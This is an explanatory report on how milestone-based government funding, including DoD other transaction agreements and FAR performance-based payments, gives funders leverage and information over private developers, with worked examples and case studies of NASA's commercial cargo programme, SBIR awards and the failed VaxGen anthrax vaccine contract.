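# Milestone-based government funding as leverage over private developers of high-risk technology

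## How a milestone-funded government contract works

In milestone-based funding, a government pays a private firm in stages to develop technology that may not work. The two sides agree in advance on a result for each stage, called a milestone, such as a completed clinical trial. The firm receives the payment for that stage, called a tranche, only after showing that it has met the milestone. Each stage ends at a gate, where the funder decides whether to continue, change or stop the project. Governments have used the method for vaccines, weapons and rockets, and the US Department of Defense (DoD) has signed prototype agreements with companies that build general-purpose AI, meaning models that many customers can use for many tasks. The method appeals to funders because a firm that wants the next tranche has a reason to accept conditions and disclose its results.

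Milestone-based contracts let an agency invest relatively small sums early and decide at each milestone whether the work deserves more, Sandeep Patel explained in Statecraft's *How to Invest Federal Funds Like a VC*. From 2020 to 2024, Patel ran the venture arm of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the US agency that pays for vaccines and drugs against public health emergencies. The arrangement also helps the firm, which may not yet know whether it wants to continue.

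### From solicitation to payment

The process starts with a solicitation, the agency's public call for offers. Slides from ACC (2019), an association of in-house lawyers, list the steps in one Pentagon procedure. The agency posts a problem, firms answer with short papers, and the firms with the best papers pitch their ideas. The agency then asks for a prototype proposal, the two sides negotiate the scope, terms and payment milestones, and a government official signs.

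The posted problem can be loosely defined. DoD's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) includes a case study on software to replace the handwritten whiteboard the Air Force used to schedule air refuelling. The problem statement had no detailed specification, so firms could propose their own approach. The contracting office took 129 days to get from proposal to award.

Richard Dunn, in the Strategic Institute's *Milestone Payments* (2019), ranks the milestone schedule second in importance only to the parties' statement of shared goals. He recounts how a company offered to negotiate the schedule and the government's official replied, "You write it." This is a poor way to start, because whoever drafts the milestones decides what the funder can later test.

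The award sets both a ceiling, which is the most the contract could ever pay, and an obligation, which is the money the government has legally committed so far, often for the first stage alone. Most of the difference consists of contract options, which let the government order further work or make further purchases at agreed terms but don't require it to. For example, the Army awarded Microsoft a ten-year agreement for augmented-reality headsets worth up to $21.9 billion. By April 2025, the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion, some 6% of the original ceiling, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The headsets had run into technical trouble and the Army had cut the programme back.

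Work then begins, and the firm submits evidence as it reaches each milestone. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for ordinary federal purchasing, strictly limits what may trigger a payment. Under FAR's *Subpart 32.10* (2026), the event must be a necessary part of the work, the contract must define success, and the government must be able to verify it readily. Signing a contract, exercising an option, or letting time pass does not count. The parties may make events cumulative, so that the firm is not paid for a later event until it has completed the earlier one. The contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, may not approve payment until the firm has accomplished the event, and can order reviews before or after payment.

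Agreements outside the FAR allow a wider range of milestones. Strategic Institute gives the example of a "soft" early milestone, such as holding an organisational meeting, which gets cash to a small company that has little. In NASA's agreement with SpaceX for the Falcon 9 rocket, some payments were due once the company had raised set amounts from outside investors. If an agreement has too few milestones, the firm runs short of cash and the manager gets too little information, but too many create more approvals than the manager can easily handle.

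A missed milestone does not automatically end a project. Dunn advises the funder to ask why the firm missed it. The funder may then withhold the payment and continue the project, redefine the milestone, or terminate the project.

### One vaccine contract through three gates

Suppose the Army wants a vaccine against a rare virus and signs an agreement with a small biotechnology firm. The agreement has a ceiling of $200 million (all sums in this example are invented), divided into stages of $20 million, $130 million and $50 million. On signing, the Army obligates the first $20 million and takes options on the other two stages.

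The first stage is proof of concept, meaning evidence that the vaccine can work at all. The firm receives $8 million when it makes a test batch to an agreed standard, and $12 million when an animal study shows that the vaccine protects against the disease. The firm submits the batch records and the study report, Army scientists check them, and the contracting officer releases the payment. The Army then decides whether to order the clinical trial, and it may decline even if the vaccine protected the animals.

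If the Army goes ahead, it obligates another $130 million. The firm earns $40 million of this when half the volunteers have received the vaccine, and $90 million when the final report meets the agreed standard of safety and efficacy. The remaining $50 million depends on a regulatory milestone, approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Because the FDA makes that decision, the firm cannot earn this payment by persuading the Army to interpret the data generously.

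| Gate | Ceiling | Obligated so far | Evidence owed | What the firm loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | $200m | $20m | Batch records and an animal study showing protection | The $12m tranche and the chance of $180m in later stages |
| Clinical trial | $200m | $150m | Trial data and a final report that meets the agreed standard | The $90m tranche and the chance of the last $50m |
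| Regulatory approval | $200m | $200m | The FDA's approval | The $50m tranche and a likely order for doses |

At every gate the firm also loses whatever it has spent beyond the tranches it has received. The ceiling excludes the order for doses because that order would be follow-on production, a separate and larger purchase after a successful prototype. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, DoD may make that purchase without a new competition if it chose the firm competitively and the firm completed the prototype successfully. A related power covers contracts that follow a general solicitation and a review of proposals. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, Congress has widened that power to include all commercial products and services.

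### Who pays for a failure

Milestone payment is one of several ways to fund the same trial, and they differ most clearly when the trial fails. Suppose the trial costs the firm $140 million, runs to the end, and shows that the vaccine does not protect anyone.

| Arrangement | What triggers payment | Government pays | Firm bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone payment | Each agreed result | $40m | $100m |
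| Cost reimbursement | Allowable costs, as the firm incurs them | About $140m | Little or nothing |
| Unconditional grant of $130m | The award itself | $130m | $10m |
| Prize of $130m | Success in the trial | Nothing | $140m |
| Advance purchase | Delivery of approved doses | Nothing | $140m |

Grants and cost-reimbursement contracts are what economists call push funding. They pay for development whether or not a usable product results, so the taxpayer carries most of the risk. Prizes and advance purchases are pull funding. They promise money for a finished result, so the firm carries the risk until it produces one. A prize rewards the achievement itself, while an advance purchase also requires the firm to manufacture and deliver the product. Milestone payments divide the risk between the taxpayer and the firm, and the contract's drafters set each side's share by deciding how much to pay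 for the early, easier results.

The tranches total $130 million, so the firm in the example would be $10 million short on the trial even if it succeeded. The shortfall may be deliberate. Strategic Institute describes payments set below expected cost as informal cost sharing, which makes sense when success could be worth many times what it costs to achieve.

Pull funding is hard on a small firm, which must raise $140 million elsewhere with only a promise of later payment. With push funding, a firm can finish development and find no buyer. Agencies therefore combine the two. *Why BARDA Deserves More Funding* (2022), from the Washington think tank IFP, lists prizes, milestone-based awards and advance market commitments among the methods open to BARDA. Patel told Statecraft that firms most often ask what money will follow if they succeed. Governments are the only market for an Ebola vaccine,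 and he saw Project BioShield, the BARDA programme that buys products for the national stockpile, as part of the answer.

An agency can also reimburse a developer's costs throughout a stage and use the milestone only to decide whether to order the next one. The government then pays in full for the stage even if it fails.

### Standard contracts and other transaction agreements

In a standard contract under the FAR, milestone payments are called performance-based payments. They count as financing, an advance on the price of things the government has not yet accepted. The FAR allows them only for fixed-price work, not for cost-reimbursement items, and caps them at 90% of the price. The government deducts them from later delivery payments and can recover them if the firm defaults. Under the FAR, they are the preferred form of government financing wherever they are practical. But Dunn reported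 in 2019 that agencies made little use of them, and he thought it illogical that defence rules required firms to track their costs on a fixed-price job.

The main alternative is the other transaction agreement (OTA), a term DoD explains as covering transactions other than contracts, grants or cooperative agreements. An OTA still binds both sides. *The Government Contractor* describes OTAs as enforceable contracts that are not procurement contracts, so the standard purchasing rules do not govern them. NASA pioneered OTAs after 1958. Congress authorized DoD to use them for research in 1989 and later for prototypes and production. Payment may be based on milestones, expenditure, a fixed price or a mixture, according to the *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University.

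For prototypes the U.S. Code sets conditions, of which a project must meet one:

- a nontraditional defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- every significant participant outside the government is a small business or a nontraditional contractor;
- sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

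"Nontraditional" has little to do with size, and GAO counts both Microsoft and AstraZeneca as nontraditional. "Prototype" is also a broad term that covers a proof of concept, a business process or a new military use of a commercial technology.

The statute sets the level of approval by an agreement's expected cost, including all options. That figure is close to the ceiling and may be far above the obligation. The $200 million vaccine agreement would need a written finding from the head of the contracting office, although the Army committed only $20 million on the first day. Above $500 million, a more senior official must decide, and the defence committees of Congress must get 30 days' notice.

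### Stopping the work

The cheapest way for the government to end a contract is to let an option lapse. The firm finishes its current stage, collects what it has earned, and has no claim on the rest of the contract ceiling.

The government can stop the work partway through by terminating the contract for convenience. Under FAR's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), the contracting officer need only determine that stopping is in the government's interest, even if the firm has done nothing wrong. The firm can claim its costs so far, a reasonable profit on the work done and the expense of settling the contract, within the contract price and minus what it has already received. It can't recover the profit it expected on the remaining work.

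Suppose the vaccine firm held a standard contract of this kind and the Army stopped the trial when the firm had spent $70 million and received $40 million. The firm's claim would start from the $30 million it had spent but not received. But the firm was on course to spend $140 million and receive $130 million in tranches. If the proof-of-concept stage broke even, the whole contract was heading for a loss. The officer allows no profit on such a contract and reduces the settlement to match the rate of loss.

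Termination for default is much harsher. FAR's *Default (Fixed-Price Research and Development)* (1984) lets the government terminate a contract if the firm misses its deadline, or if it endangers the work or breaks another term and does not fix the problem within 10 days of notice. The government may then buy similar work elsewhere, charge the firm for the extra cost, and recover its performance-based payments. The firm does not owe the extra cost if it defaulted for reasons beyond its control, such as an epidemic or a strike. If the finding of default proves wrong, the firm has the same rights as after a termination for convenience.

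On a plain reading of the clause, whether a failed experiment is a default depends on what the firm promised. If it promised to run a trial and ran it properly, it has met its obligation even if the vaccine did nothing. A firm that promised a working vaccine by a certain date is in a weaker position.

These FAR clauses apply to an OTA only if the parties write them in, so the parties negotiate its exit terms. The FAR is also being rewritten. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three releases of proposed rules in June, and *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) puts the eventual total at 12 rules. Agencies already use interim versions. The interim version on termination did not change the wording of the contract clauses, according to DOE's *PF 2025-64 Class Deviation to Adopt Revolutionary FAR Overhaul (RFO) Part 49* (2025). A further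 proposal would cut the time for submitting a settlement claim from one year to 90 days, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026).

### Information rights

Information rights are the terms that entitle the funder to data, test results, inspections or briefings. Standard contracts include many of these rights by default. The contracting officer can ask bidders how they expect to spend the money, and can review the work around each payment. After a termination for convenience, FAR terms require the firm to hand over, if directed, the partly finished plans and information that the completed contract would have required, and to keep its records on the terminated work open to the government for three years after settlement. GAO examined 18 weapon projects that had used prototype OTAs and found that officials planned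 to move ten of them to standard contracts for production, partly to get a better view of contractors' costs.

In an OTA, the funder has to negotiate for most of the information it wants. The statutes that usually settle rights in inventions and technical data do not apply, as ACC notes. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) presents the freedom to negotiate these terms as an attraction for commercial companies. An Army negotiator who forgot to ask for the raw data from the vaccine trial might receive only a summary. Outsiders may see even less, since the statute on research OTAs shields certain information from freedom-of-information requests for five years (govinfo).

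Under the U.S. Code, a prototype OTA that pays more than $5 million must let the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, examine the participants' records for up to three years after the final payment. The contracting office can waive this requirement if it notifies Congress beforehand. The requirement also does not apply to a firm that, in the preceding year, made no other agreement giving a government body audit access. This exemption may well cover the newcomers that OTAs are meant to attract.

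## Why staged payment gives the funder leverage and information

Staged payment does not automatically give the funder leverage or information. The threat of withholding a payment has little effect on a firm that has better offers elsewhere or expects the funder to pay even if it misses the milestone.

### The value of being able to stop

Suppose a project has three stages that cost $10 million, $30 million and $60 million, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The finished product is worth $500 million to the funder. All three stages must succeed, so the chance of a finished product is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. The product's expected value at the start is 0.12 × $500 million = $60 million.

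A funder that commits all 100 at the start therefore expects to lose 40. A funder that pays stage by stage always spends the first 10, but it spends the 30 only if the first stage succeeds, and the 60 only if the first two both succeed, which happens 15% of the time. Its expected cost is:

10 + (0.3 × 30) + (0.15 × 60) = 28

The expected value of the product is still 60, but the project is now worth +32. That is 72 more than before, because the funder no longer spends money on a project that has already failed. The funder saves 90 when the first stage fails, which happens 70% of the time, and 60 when the second stage fails after the first has succeeded.

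The project also looks better at each gate it passes:

| Decision | Cost of next stage | Chance of a finished product | Expected further spending | Net value of going on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 12% | 28 | +32 |
| After the first stage | 30 | 40% | 60 | +140 |
| After the second stage | 60 | 80% | 60 | +340 |

The order of the stages strongly affects the expected cost. In this example the first stage is the cheapest and the riskiest, so most failures happen before the funder has spent much. If the stages ran in reverse order, the expected cost would be 88 and the project would be worth −28, even with a gate after every stage. Whoever drafts the milestones should therefore schedule as early as possible any cheap test that could end the project. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation*, a theoretical paper on staged contracts, gives the prototype as a typical example,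 because a financier can learn about a project's quality from it at a reduced cost.

Venture capital funds also pay in stages. Most startups fail and lose their investors' money, as Hillenbrand and Stafford point out, and staging lets the fund stop financing the unpromising ones.

Staging can also make a project more expensive. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth 2018) models a company that can run its project more cheaply if it raises more of its money at the start. The investor then gives up the value of waiting and has more money at risk if the managers misuse it. In the three-stage example, the firm would have to cut the total cost from 100 to 28 for upfront funding to match staging. But if every stage had a 95% chance of success, staging would save only about 7 of the 100, and a firm able to hire staff and order equipment for the whole project at once might well save more.

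### What the firm stands to lose

A funder has leverage if the firm would rather accept a condition than walk away. The firm accepts when

V − K ≥ O

V is the value to the firm of the remaining payments and any follow-on business, minus the cost of the work it still has to do. K is the cost of complying with a condition the funder sets. O is the firm's outside option, what it would earn if it refused the funder's terms and went elsewhere. The firm will accept the condition as long as K is no more than V − O, so V − O is a fair measure of the funder's leverage.

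The vaccine firm in the previous section has just passed proof of concept and has $180 million in tranches ahead of it. The trial will cost $140 million and the application for approval, say, another $10 million, leaving $30 million in profit. An order for doses would add $60 million in profit. If we assume for simplicity that the firm is certain to succeed, V is $90 million. The Army now asks for the raw trial data and the right to inspect the factory. Granting both would cost the firm $20 million.

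Suppose first that the Army is the only possible buyer. If the firm walked away, it could sell its equipment for perhaps $5 million. Accepting the conditions would leave it with $70 million, so it accepts. It would accept any conditions that cost it less than $85 million.

Now suppose the firm could use the same staff and factory to make a travel vaccine for hospitals and pharmacies, at a profit of $80 million. Accepting the Army's condition would still leave it with only $70 million, so it refuses. The Army could impose only conditions that cost the firm $10 million or less.

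K may also be higher for a firm with many customers. Sharing data with one agency costs about the same regardless of who else the firm serves, but a condition that changes or delays the product can reduce sales to every customer. This matters for companies that sell general-purpose AI.

V includes only what is still to come. Money the firm has already received gives it no reason to accept a new condition, unless the contract lets the funder take that money back. The table shows V over the rest of the contract, in millions of dollars, with the outside options held fixed.

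| Point in the contract | Tranches to come | Work to come | Profit on doses to come | V | Costliest condition, one buyer (O = 5) | Costliest condition, many customers (O = 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After proof of concept | 180 | 150 | 60 | 90 | 85 | 10 |
| After the trial | 50 | 10 | 60 | 100 | 95 | 20 |
| After approval | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 55 | None; the firm leaves |
| After delivery of the doses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | None |

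The Army's leverage rises slightly after the trial because the trial tranches fall $10 million short of the trial's cost, and the firm can recover that loss only by carrying on. If the Army had paid $170 million for the trial and $10 million for approval, the total would be the same, but V after the trial would fall to $60 million, all of it from the doses. A funder that wants to keep its leverage should therefore pay late. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* reports that the recommended policy in other models of staged projects with a single contractor is to hold back every payment until the end. A small firm cannot wait that long for cash, so some negotiators agree to easy early milestones and accept the loss of leverage.

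If success is uncertain, the prospect of a large order also becomes more valuable with each gate the firm passes. With the odds of the three-stage project, an order that would bring 100 in profit is worth 12 to the firm at the start, 40 after the first stage and 80 after the second. A funder that can offer such an order may therefore gain leverage until it signs. But success can also improve the firm's outside option, since good trial data may attract buyers and investors who would have ignored the idea earlier.

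### What a gate reveals and what a firm can hide

At the end of each stage, the funder learns whether the work succeeded, what it cost, how long it took and whether the firm wants to continue. A firm that declines the next stage may have found a better customer, or it may have privately concluded that the technology will fail.

This information is most useful where outsiders find a firm hard to judge. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, found that private investors act accordingly. In a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies, investors monitored more often in industries with few tangible assets, heavy research spending and market values well above book values. They also concentrated their money on early-stage and high-technology companies, where founders know far more than investors. Because investors chose how closely to monitor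 each company, the study can't show that close monitoring made companies more successful.

However, the firm usually runs the tests and writes the report. Suppose the firm in the three-stage project can pass off a failed first stage as a success, and the funder discovers the truth only at the second gate. The funder then pays for the second stage every time, so its expected cost rises from 28 to 49 and the project's value falls from +32 to +11. If the firm can disguise a failure at both gates, the funder pays the full 100 and the project's value returns to −40, as if the funder had never staged the payments.

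The funder's power to stop paying gives the firm a motive to make its early results look better than they are. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, model an entrepreneur whose investor can abandon the project after seeing early results. The entrepreneur responds with window dressing, flattering the short-term results to make abandonment less likely. For example, a firm might pick an easy animal model for its vaccine study, or finish a showy demonstration while neglecting a harder problem.

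Their remedy is convertible debt, a loan that the investor may exchange for shares. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Debt*, an earlier version of the paper, explains how it works. Flattering results still make the investor less likely to close the project, but they also make the investor more likely to convert the loan and take a share of the profits, so the entrepreneur risks losing profits by exaggerating.

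A government agency that does not take shares needs some other way to deter firms from exaggerating. An option to buy at a fixed price might work in some cases, because a firm that understates its production costs could have to fill an order at a loss. A demanding next milestone could also work, as long as the firm spends some of its own money trying to reach it.

### Progress that the funder cannot check

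Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, study the harder case where the funder cannot verify intermediate progress. In their model, a project needs two breakthroughs. Only the firm knows when it has made the first, but everyone can see the second because it completes the project. The firm can also secretly divert money for its own benefit, which slows the work.

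The obvious contract pays a reward for finishing the whole project by a single deadline. This works well for a project that needs one breakthrough. If the project needs two, a firm that has not made the first as the deadline approaches has little hope of making both, so at some point it stops trying and diverts the money. The funder would like to dismiss a firm that has made no progress by then, but if it threatens to do so, every firm will claim to have made progress.

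Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. To use invented numbers, the Army might guarantee funding for 18 months and then ask the firm whether it has made the first breakthrough. If the firm says yes, it gets nine more months to finish, and the project ends if it doesn't finish in that time. If the firm says no, it goes on probation, with a 10% chance each month that the Army ends the project, until it reports the breakthrough and gets the same nine months.

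A firm that falsely reports a breakthrough has nine months to make two, so lying gains it little. A firm that has made the breakthrough wants to report it, because while on probation it might lose the project at any moment. Probation ends at a random time because a fixed dismissal date would push every unsuccessful firm to make a false report just before it.

Green and Taylor draw some practical conclusions from variants of the model:

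- The funder gains by making each progress report slightly costly to submit, so a certain amount of paperwork is useful in itself.
- The funder gains if the first stage is moderately harder than the second, though it loses if the first is far too hard.
- The funder loses if it keeps the firm from learning about its own progress.

The model leaves out one of the main reasons for staging, which is to find out early whether the technology works. In the model, both sides know from the start that the project is good, and the funder's only worry is whether the firm is working on it. In the three-stage example, the technology itself may fail, and an early report of failure saves the cost of the later stages. The model also depends on the funder being willing to carry out a random termination. Green and Taylor know of no funder that announces random terminations, although they see something similar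 in US research agencies' vague warnings that late reports may cost a grantee money.

Standard federal contracts avoid part of the difficulty because the FAR allows payment only for events that the government can readily verify. But when deciding whether to order the next stage, an official may have to rely on the firm's own account of how close it is to a breakthrough. False accounts seem to be common. In a 2006 survey that Green and Taylor cite, 86% of software practitioners said they had come across false reports on projects.

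### Why a funder may keep paying for a failing project

A gate gives the funder no leverage if the firm knows it will pass whatever happens. Suppose the funder in the three-stage example has spent 40 on the first two stages and then learns that the finished product will be worth 70 instead of 500. Suppose also that the last stage, which costs 60, is now certain to work. The 40 is gone either way, so continuing leaves the funder 10 better off than stopping. It therefore continues, even though it would never have started a project that costs 100 and yields 70.

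The firm may have known from the start that the product would disappoint. If it benefits from staying funded, it still has an incentive to apply, because it can predict that the funder will pay for the last stage. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. János Kornai described it in socialist economies, where firms expected the state to cover their losses and gave little attention to profit.

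*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) explains how the problem can arise without any political favouritism. In its model, a good project takes one period and one unit of capital. A poor project takes two periods and two units, and returns less than two. The bank cannot tell them apart until it has lent the first unit. By then that unit is spent, so the bank lends the second if it will bring back more than one unit. A poor project that will return 1.3 therefore gets its second unit, and the bank loses 0.7 overall. The bank would like to promise never to refinance, but it and the entrepreneur would both gain by breaking that promise.

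The threat to stop becomes credible if capital is divided between two banks with one unit each. The first bank can raise the return on a poor project by supervising it closely, but it has no money left for the second period, so it must bring in the second bank. The second bank cannot see how closely the first has supervised, and it wants a share of the proceeds. The first bank now keeps only part of what its supervision earns, so it supervises less. If this lowers the expected return from 1.3 to 0.9, neither bank will finance the second period. Entrepreneurs with poor projects can foresee this, so they no longer apply.

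Splitting the money between two banks changes the outcome only when the return on the second unit is above one with a single bank and below one with two. The arrangement that stops poor projects can also deny funding to excellent projects that take a long time, so capable entrepreneurs choose quick projects with modest profits. This is a serious drawback for a government paying for technology that may take a decade to develop.

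Governments may be especially prone to soft budgets. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the contrast between one financier and many is sharper if the single financier seeks social benefit instead of profit. They also accept that political concerns, such as avoiding unemployment, play a part. Indecision can have a similar effect. In a model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, the best response to a late setback is to choose at random between cancelling the project and extending it. A sponsor that can't commit to this random choice gives the contractor more time.

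A second supplier also makes stopping easier by reducing what the funder loses when it stops. In the example, the funder paid 60 to finish a product worth 70 because it had no alternative. If a rival firm were about to deliver something similar, the failing firm's version might add only 20, so the funder would stop.

Paying two firms through the early stages can be worth the money even if the funder never has to threaten either one. Suppose two firms attempt the three-stage project, their chances of success are independent, and a second finished product adds no value. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%. The expected cost doubles to 56, the expected value rises to about 113, and the net value rises from 32 to about 57. If both firms rely on the same doubtful technique, their chances are not independent and the gain is smaller.

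### NASA's commercial cargo programme

NASA had two suppliers when it faced this decision in 2007. The space shuttle was due to retire in 2010, and the agency needed another way to carry cargo to the International Space Station. It set aside $500 million for private firms to develop and demonstrate vehicles. In August 2006 it signed agreements worth up to $278 million with SpaceX and up to $207 million with Rocketplane Kistler, according to GAO's *Commercial Partners Are Making Progress, but Face Aggressive Schedules* (2009). Each firm proposed milestones and negotiated them with NASA, which paid for each milestone only after a review confirmed that the firm had met it.

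Rocketplane Kistler, like SpaceX, had fundraising milestones to meet. FlightGlobal reported that the company planned to raise $416 million by February 2008 and had an initial $40 million from its strategic partners. It then missed its fourth milestone, a second round of private finance, and its fifth, a critical design review of its pressurised cargo module.

NASA renegotiated Rocketplane Kistler's financing deadline to May 2007, but the firm still missed it, according to the Space.com article *Rocketplane Kistler Appeals NASA Decision to Terminate COTS Agreement*. *Time Runs out for RpK; New COTS Competition Starts Immediately* reports that NASA gave formal notice on 7 September. On 18 October, NASA announced that it had ended the agreement and would open a new competition for the remaining $174.7 million (Satellite Today, 2007). That balance implies that NASA had paid the firm about $32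 million, or 16% of the ceiling.

By then SpaceX had completed six milestones and earned $95 million. GAO found that it completed its first 14 milestones on time, although NASA and SpaceX had reset some of the dates in February 2008. That month NASA also gave Orbital Sciences, the winner of the new competition, an agreement worth $170 million. *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler, 2014), NASA's history of the programme, records that both firms delivered cargo to the station, SpaceX in May 2012 and Orbital in September 2013.

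Several conditions made it easy to stop paying Rocketplane Kistler. NASA had spent little on the firm, SpaceX was still meeting its milestones, and other companies could bid for the unspent money. NASA did not hold most of the capital the firm needed, so it could not easily rescue the project alone. In that respect, private investors resembled Dewatripont and Maskin's second bank. NASA could also easily verify that the firm had missed its milestone, which was to raise money.

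But meeting a financing milestone depends on the mood of investors as well as the quality of the project. The Space Review reported that people blamed the firm's failure on everything from a tough market to mixed messages from NASA. Five other companies signed unfunded agreements with NASA, and all of them either pulled out or made limited progress, partly because they struggled to attract investors. NASA could not tell from the milestone whether it had dropped a poor project or merely an unlucky one.

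Leverage also shifted from NASA to the firms as the shuttle's retirement approached. NASA had originally planned to buy deliveries only after the firms had demonstrated their vehicles, but it awarded Orbital a resupply contract in December 2008, almost five years before Orbital's spacecraft first reached the station. By mid-2009 NASA was counting on the two firms for almost half of the dry cargo the station would need from 2010 to 2015, and GAO warned that delays would force NASA to use the station less. SpaceX's last demonstration flight had already slipped from March 2010, the date it and NASA had agreed on in 2008, to May 2010 at the earliest. In 2007 NASA could have replaced a late supplier with little disruption, but by 2009 it would have had to do without that supplier's cargo while it looked for another.

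### Evidence from small-business awards

The US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which funds young technology firms in two phases, allows a more systematic look at what each stage achieves. In 2013, a first-phase award from the Department of Energy (DOE) paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of proof-of-concept work. Winners could then apply for a second award of up to $1 million, paid over two years.

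In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) measured the effect of the first award by comparing firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost, a method called regression discontinuity design. DOE officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many awards there would be, so firms just above and below the cutoff were much alike, and chance largely decided which of them received the money. A later report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013.

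*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), an earlier version of the study, found that the small first award raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. Winners had about 2.5 times as many patents as similar losers when patents were weighted by how often later patents cited them, but only about 30% more in another statistical model. The 2019 report also found that winners had about 19% more employees and 15% more revenue than they would have had without the award.

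The second award achieved much less for its size. It roughly doubled citation-weighted patents among firms with no earlier awards, but this effect shrank and lost statistical significance once Howell included previous winners. She found no significant effect on employment, payroll, revenue or wages. Her method was weaker here, because each competition had too few second-phase applicants to compare those near the cutoff. She instead compared winners and losers directly, which should have overstated the award's effect if DOE picked the better firms.

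In 2012 the Department of Energy (DOE) spent $38 million on 257 first-phase awards and $112 million on 111 second-phase awards. Howell calculates that the $112 million could have paid for about 750 more first-phase awards, but she does not recommend the change. Firms might not apply for the first award without the prospect of the second, and second-phase winners may file fewer patents because they are busy bringing a product to market. Comparing winners and losers can also miss benefits to others. A recent review, Cohen et al. (2026), concludes that DOE's awards can stimulate complementary innovation at other firms.

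The result that matters most for leverage is that about 37% of first-phase winners never applied for the second award. Among winners that had raised venture capital within two years of the first award, the share was 55%. Grantees and investors told Howell that applying and reporting were so onerous that a firm with private money might not bother. In terms of the inequality, private investment had improved the firms' outside option, and the paperwork had raised K.

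Choice explains only part of this. A firm could not apply if an outside investor owned more than half of it, and some firms had changed their plans or failed to prove their concept. Whatever the reason, many of the firms that investors liked best left before the next stage. NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of her own research, calls this adverse selection, meaning that the pool of applicants got worse.

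DOE had little other leverage over these firms. Howell (2017), in slides on the programme, notes that the awards came without cost sharing, equity, monitoring or the prospect of a government purchase. Even so, the director of one DOE programme told her that first-phase winners willingly reported their progress well beyond the minimum, and took this as a sign of how much they wanted the second award. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the theory that a firm hoping for another payment has a reason to tell the funder more than the contract requires.

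None of this compares a staged programme with an unstaged one, so it cannot show how much the gate contributed. In a newer study, also summarised by NBER, Howell and three colleagues tested how tightly the funder should define the work. From 2018 the US Air Force ran two kinds of small-business competition side by side. Conventional competitions named a narrow need, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft, while open ones let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force could use. Winning an open award increased a firm's patenting and its chances of raising venture capital and having the military adopt its technology. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on any of these.

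Part of the difference arose because the open competitions attracted younger firms with less defence business. But open awards also helped more among firms that had entered both kinds of competition. An agency may therefore get more from a firm by letting it choose the technical approach and demanding only evidence that the approach works than by using its leverage to dictate the approach.

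## The failed anthrax vaccine contract and the creation of BARDA

The US government adopted milestone payments for biodefence purchases after a large contract without them failed. In 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) agreed to buy a new anthrax vaccine from a small company for $877.5 million, payable on delivery. Two years later the company had delivered nothing and HHS ended the contract. Congress then created BARDA and allowed HHS to pay firms for some of their progress before delivery.

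### An advance purchase from a small company

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores sickened 22 people in the United States and killed five of them, according to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), an audit of the vaccine contract. The country already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, but it took six doses over 18 months and a booster every year. HHS wanted a vaccine that worked in three doses or fewer.

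Firms had little reason to develop an anthrax vaccine, because the government would be almost the only customer. Project BioShield, enacted in July 2004, gave them a guaranteed market. HHS could commit money to a product that still needed years of development, but it would pay the company only when it delivered the finished product (Congressional Research Service, 2007). This was pull funding, so the firm still bore the risk that the vaccine would fail.

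The first BioShield contract went to VaxGen, a Californian biotechnology company, in November 2004. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses of anthrax vaccine at $11.70 each within three years, provided the FDA cleared the vaccine for emergency use, according to The Pink Sheet's *Anthrax Vaccine Is HHS' First Contract Award Under Project BioShield*. The first 25 million doses were due within two years.

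The vaccine was far from ready. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), another part of HHS, had been reimbursing VaxGen and a British firm, Avecia, for developing rival versions since 2002. VaxGen was at least a year from finishing the phase 2 trials, which would determine the dose. It was also still testing whether the vaccine stayed safe and potent in storage, as a stockpiled vaccine must. Industry experts told GAO that no company was likely to produce 75 million finished doses within two years from this point.

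### How the contract failed

VaxGen's officials told GAO that they had known the odds were poor but had counted on HHS to be flexible about the deadlines. At first HHS was flexible, and in May 2006 it gave the company another two years to begin deliveries. The extension did not commit HHS to extra spending, because HHS owed nothing until the doses arrived.

Meanwhile, the standard the vaccine had to meet became clearer and, in VaxGen's view, higher. In June 2005, seven months after the award, the FDA issued draft guidance on using unapproved products in an emergency. NIAID officials told GAO they had assumed that a BioShield product would need to be about 30% of the way to a licence, but the guidance described one that was 85% to 90% of the way. The price was fixed, so VaxGen would have to pay for any extra testing. The company asked for compensation, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's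 *VaxGen asks HHS for compensation after the agency modifies testing requirements*.

HHS replied to GAO that every drug developer is responsible for keeping in touch with the FDA, and that VaxGen had not asked until December 2005 what data it needed for emergency use. The company probably should have asked sooner. But HHS had also signed a fixed-price contract with a two-year deadline before the FDA had said what it would accept.

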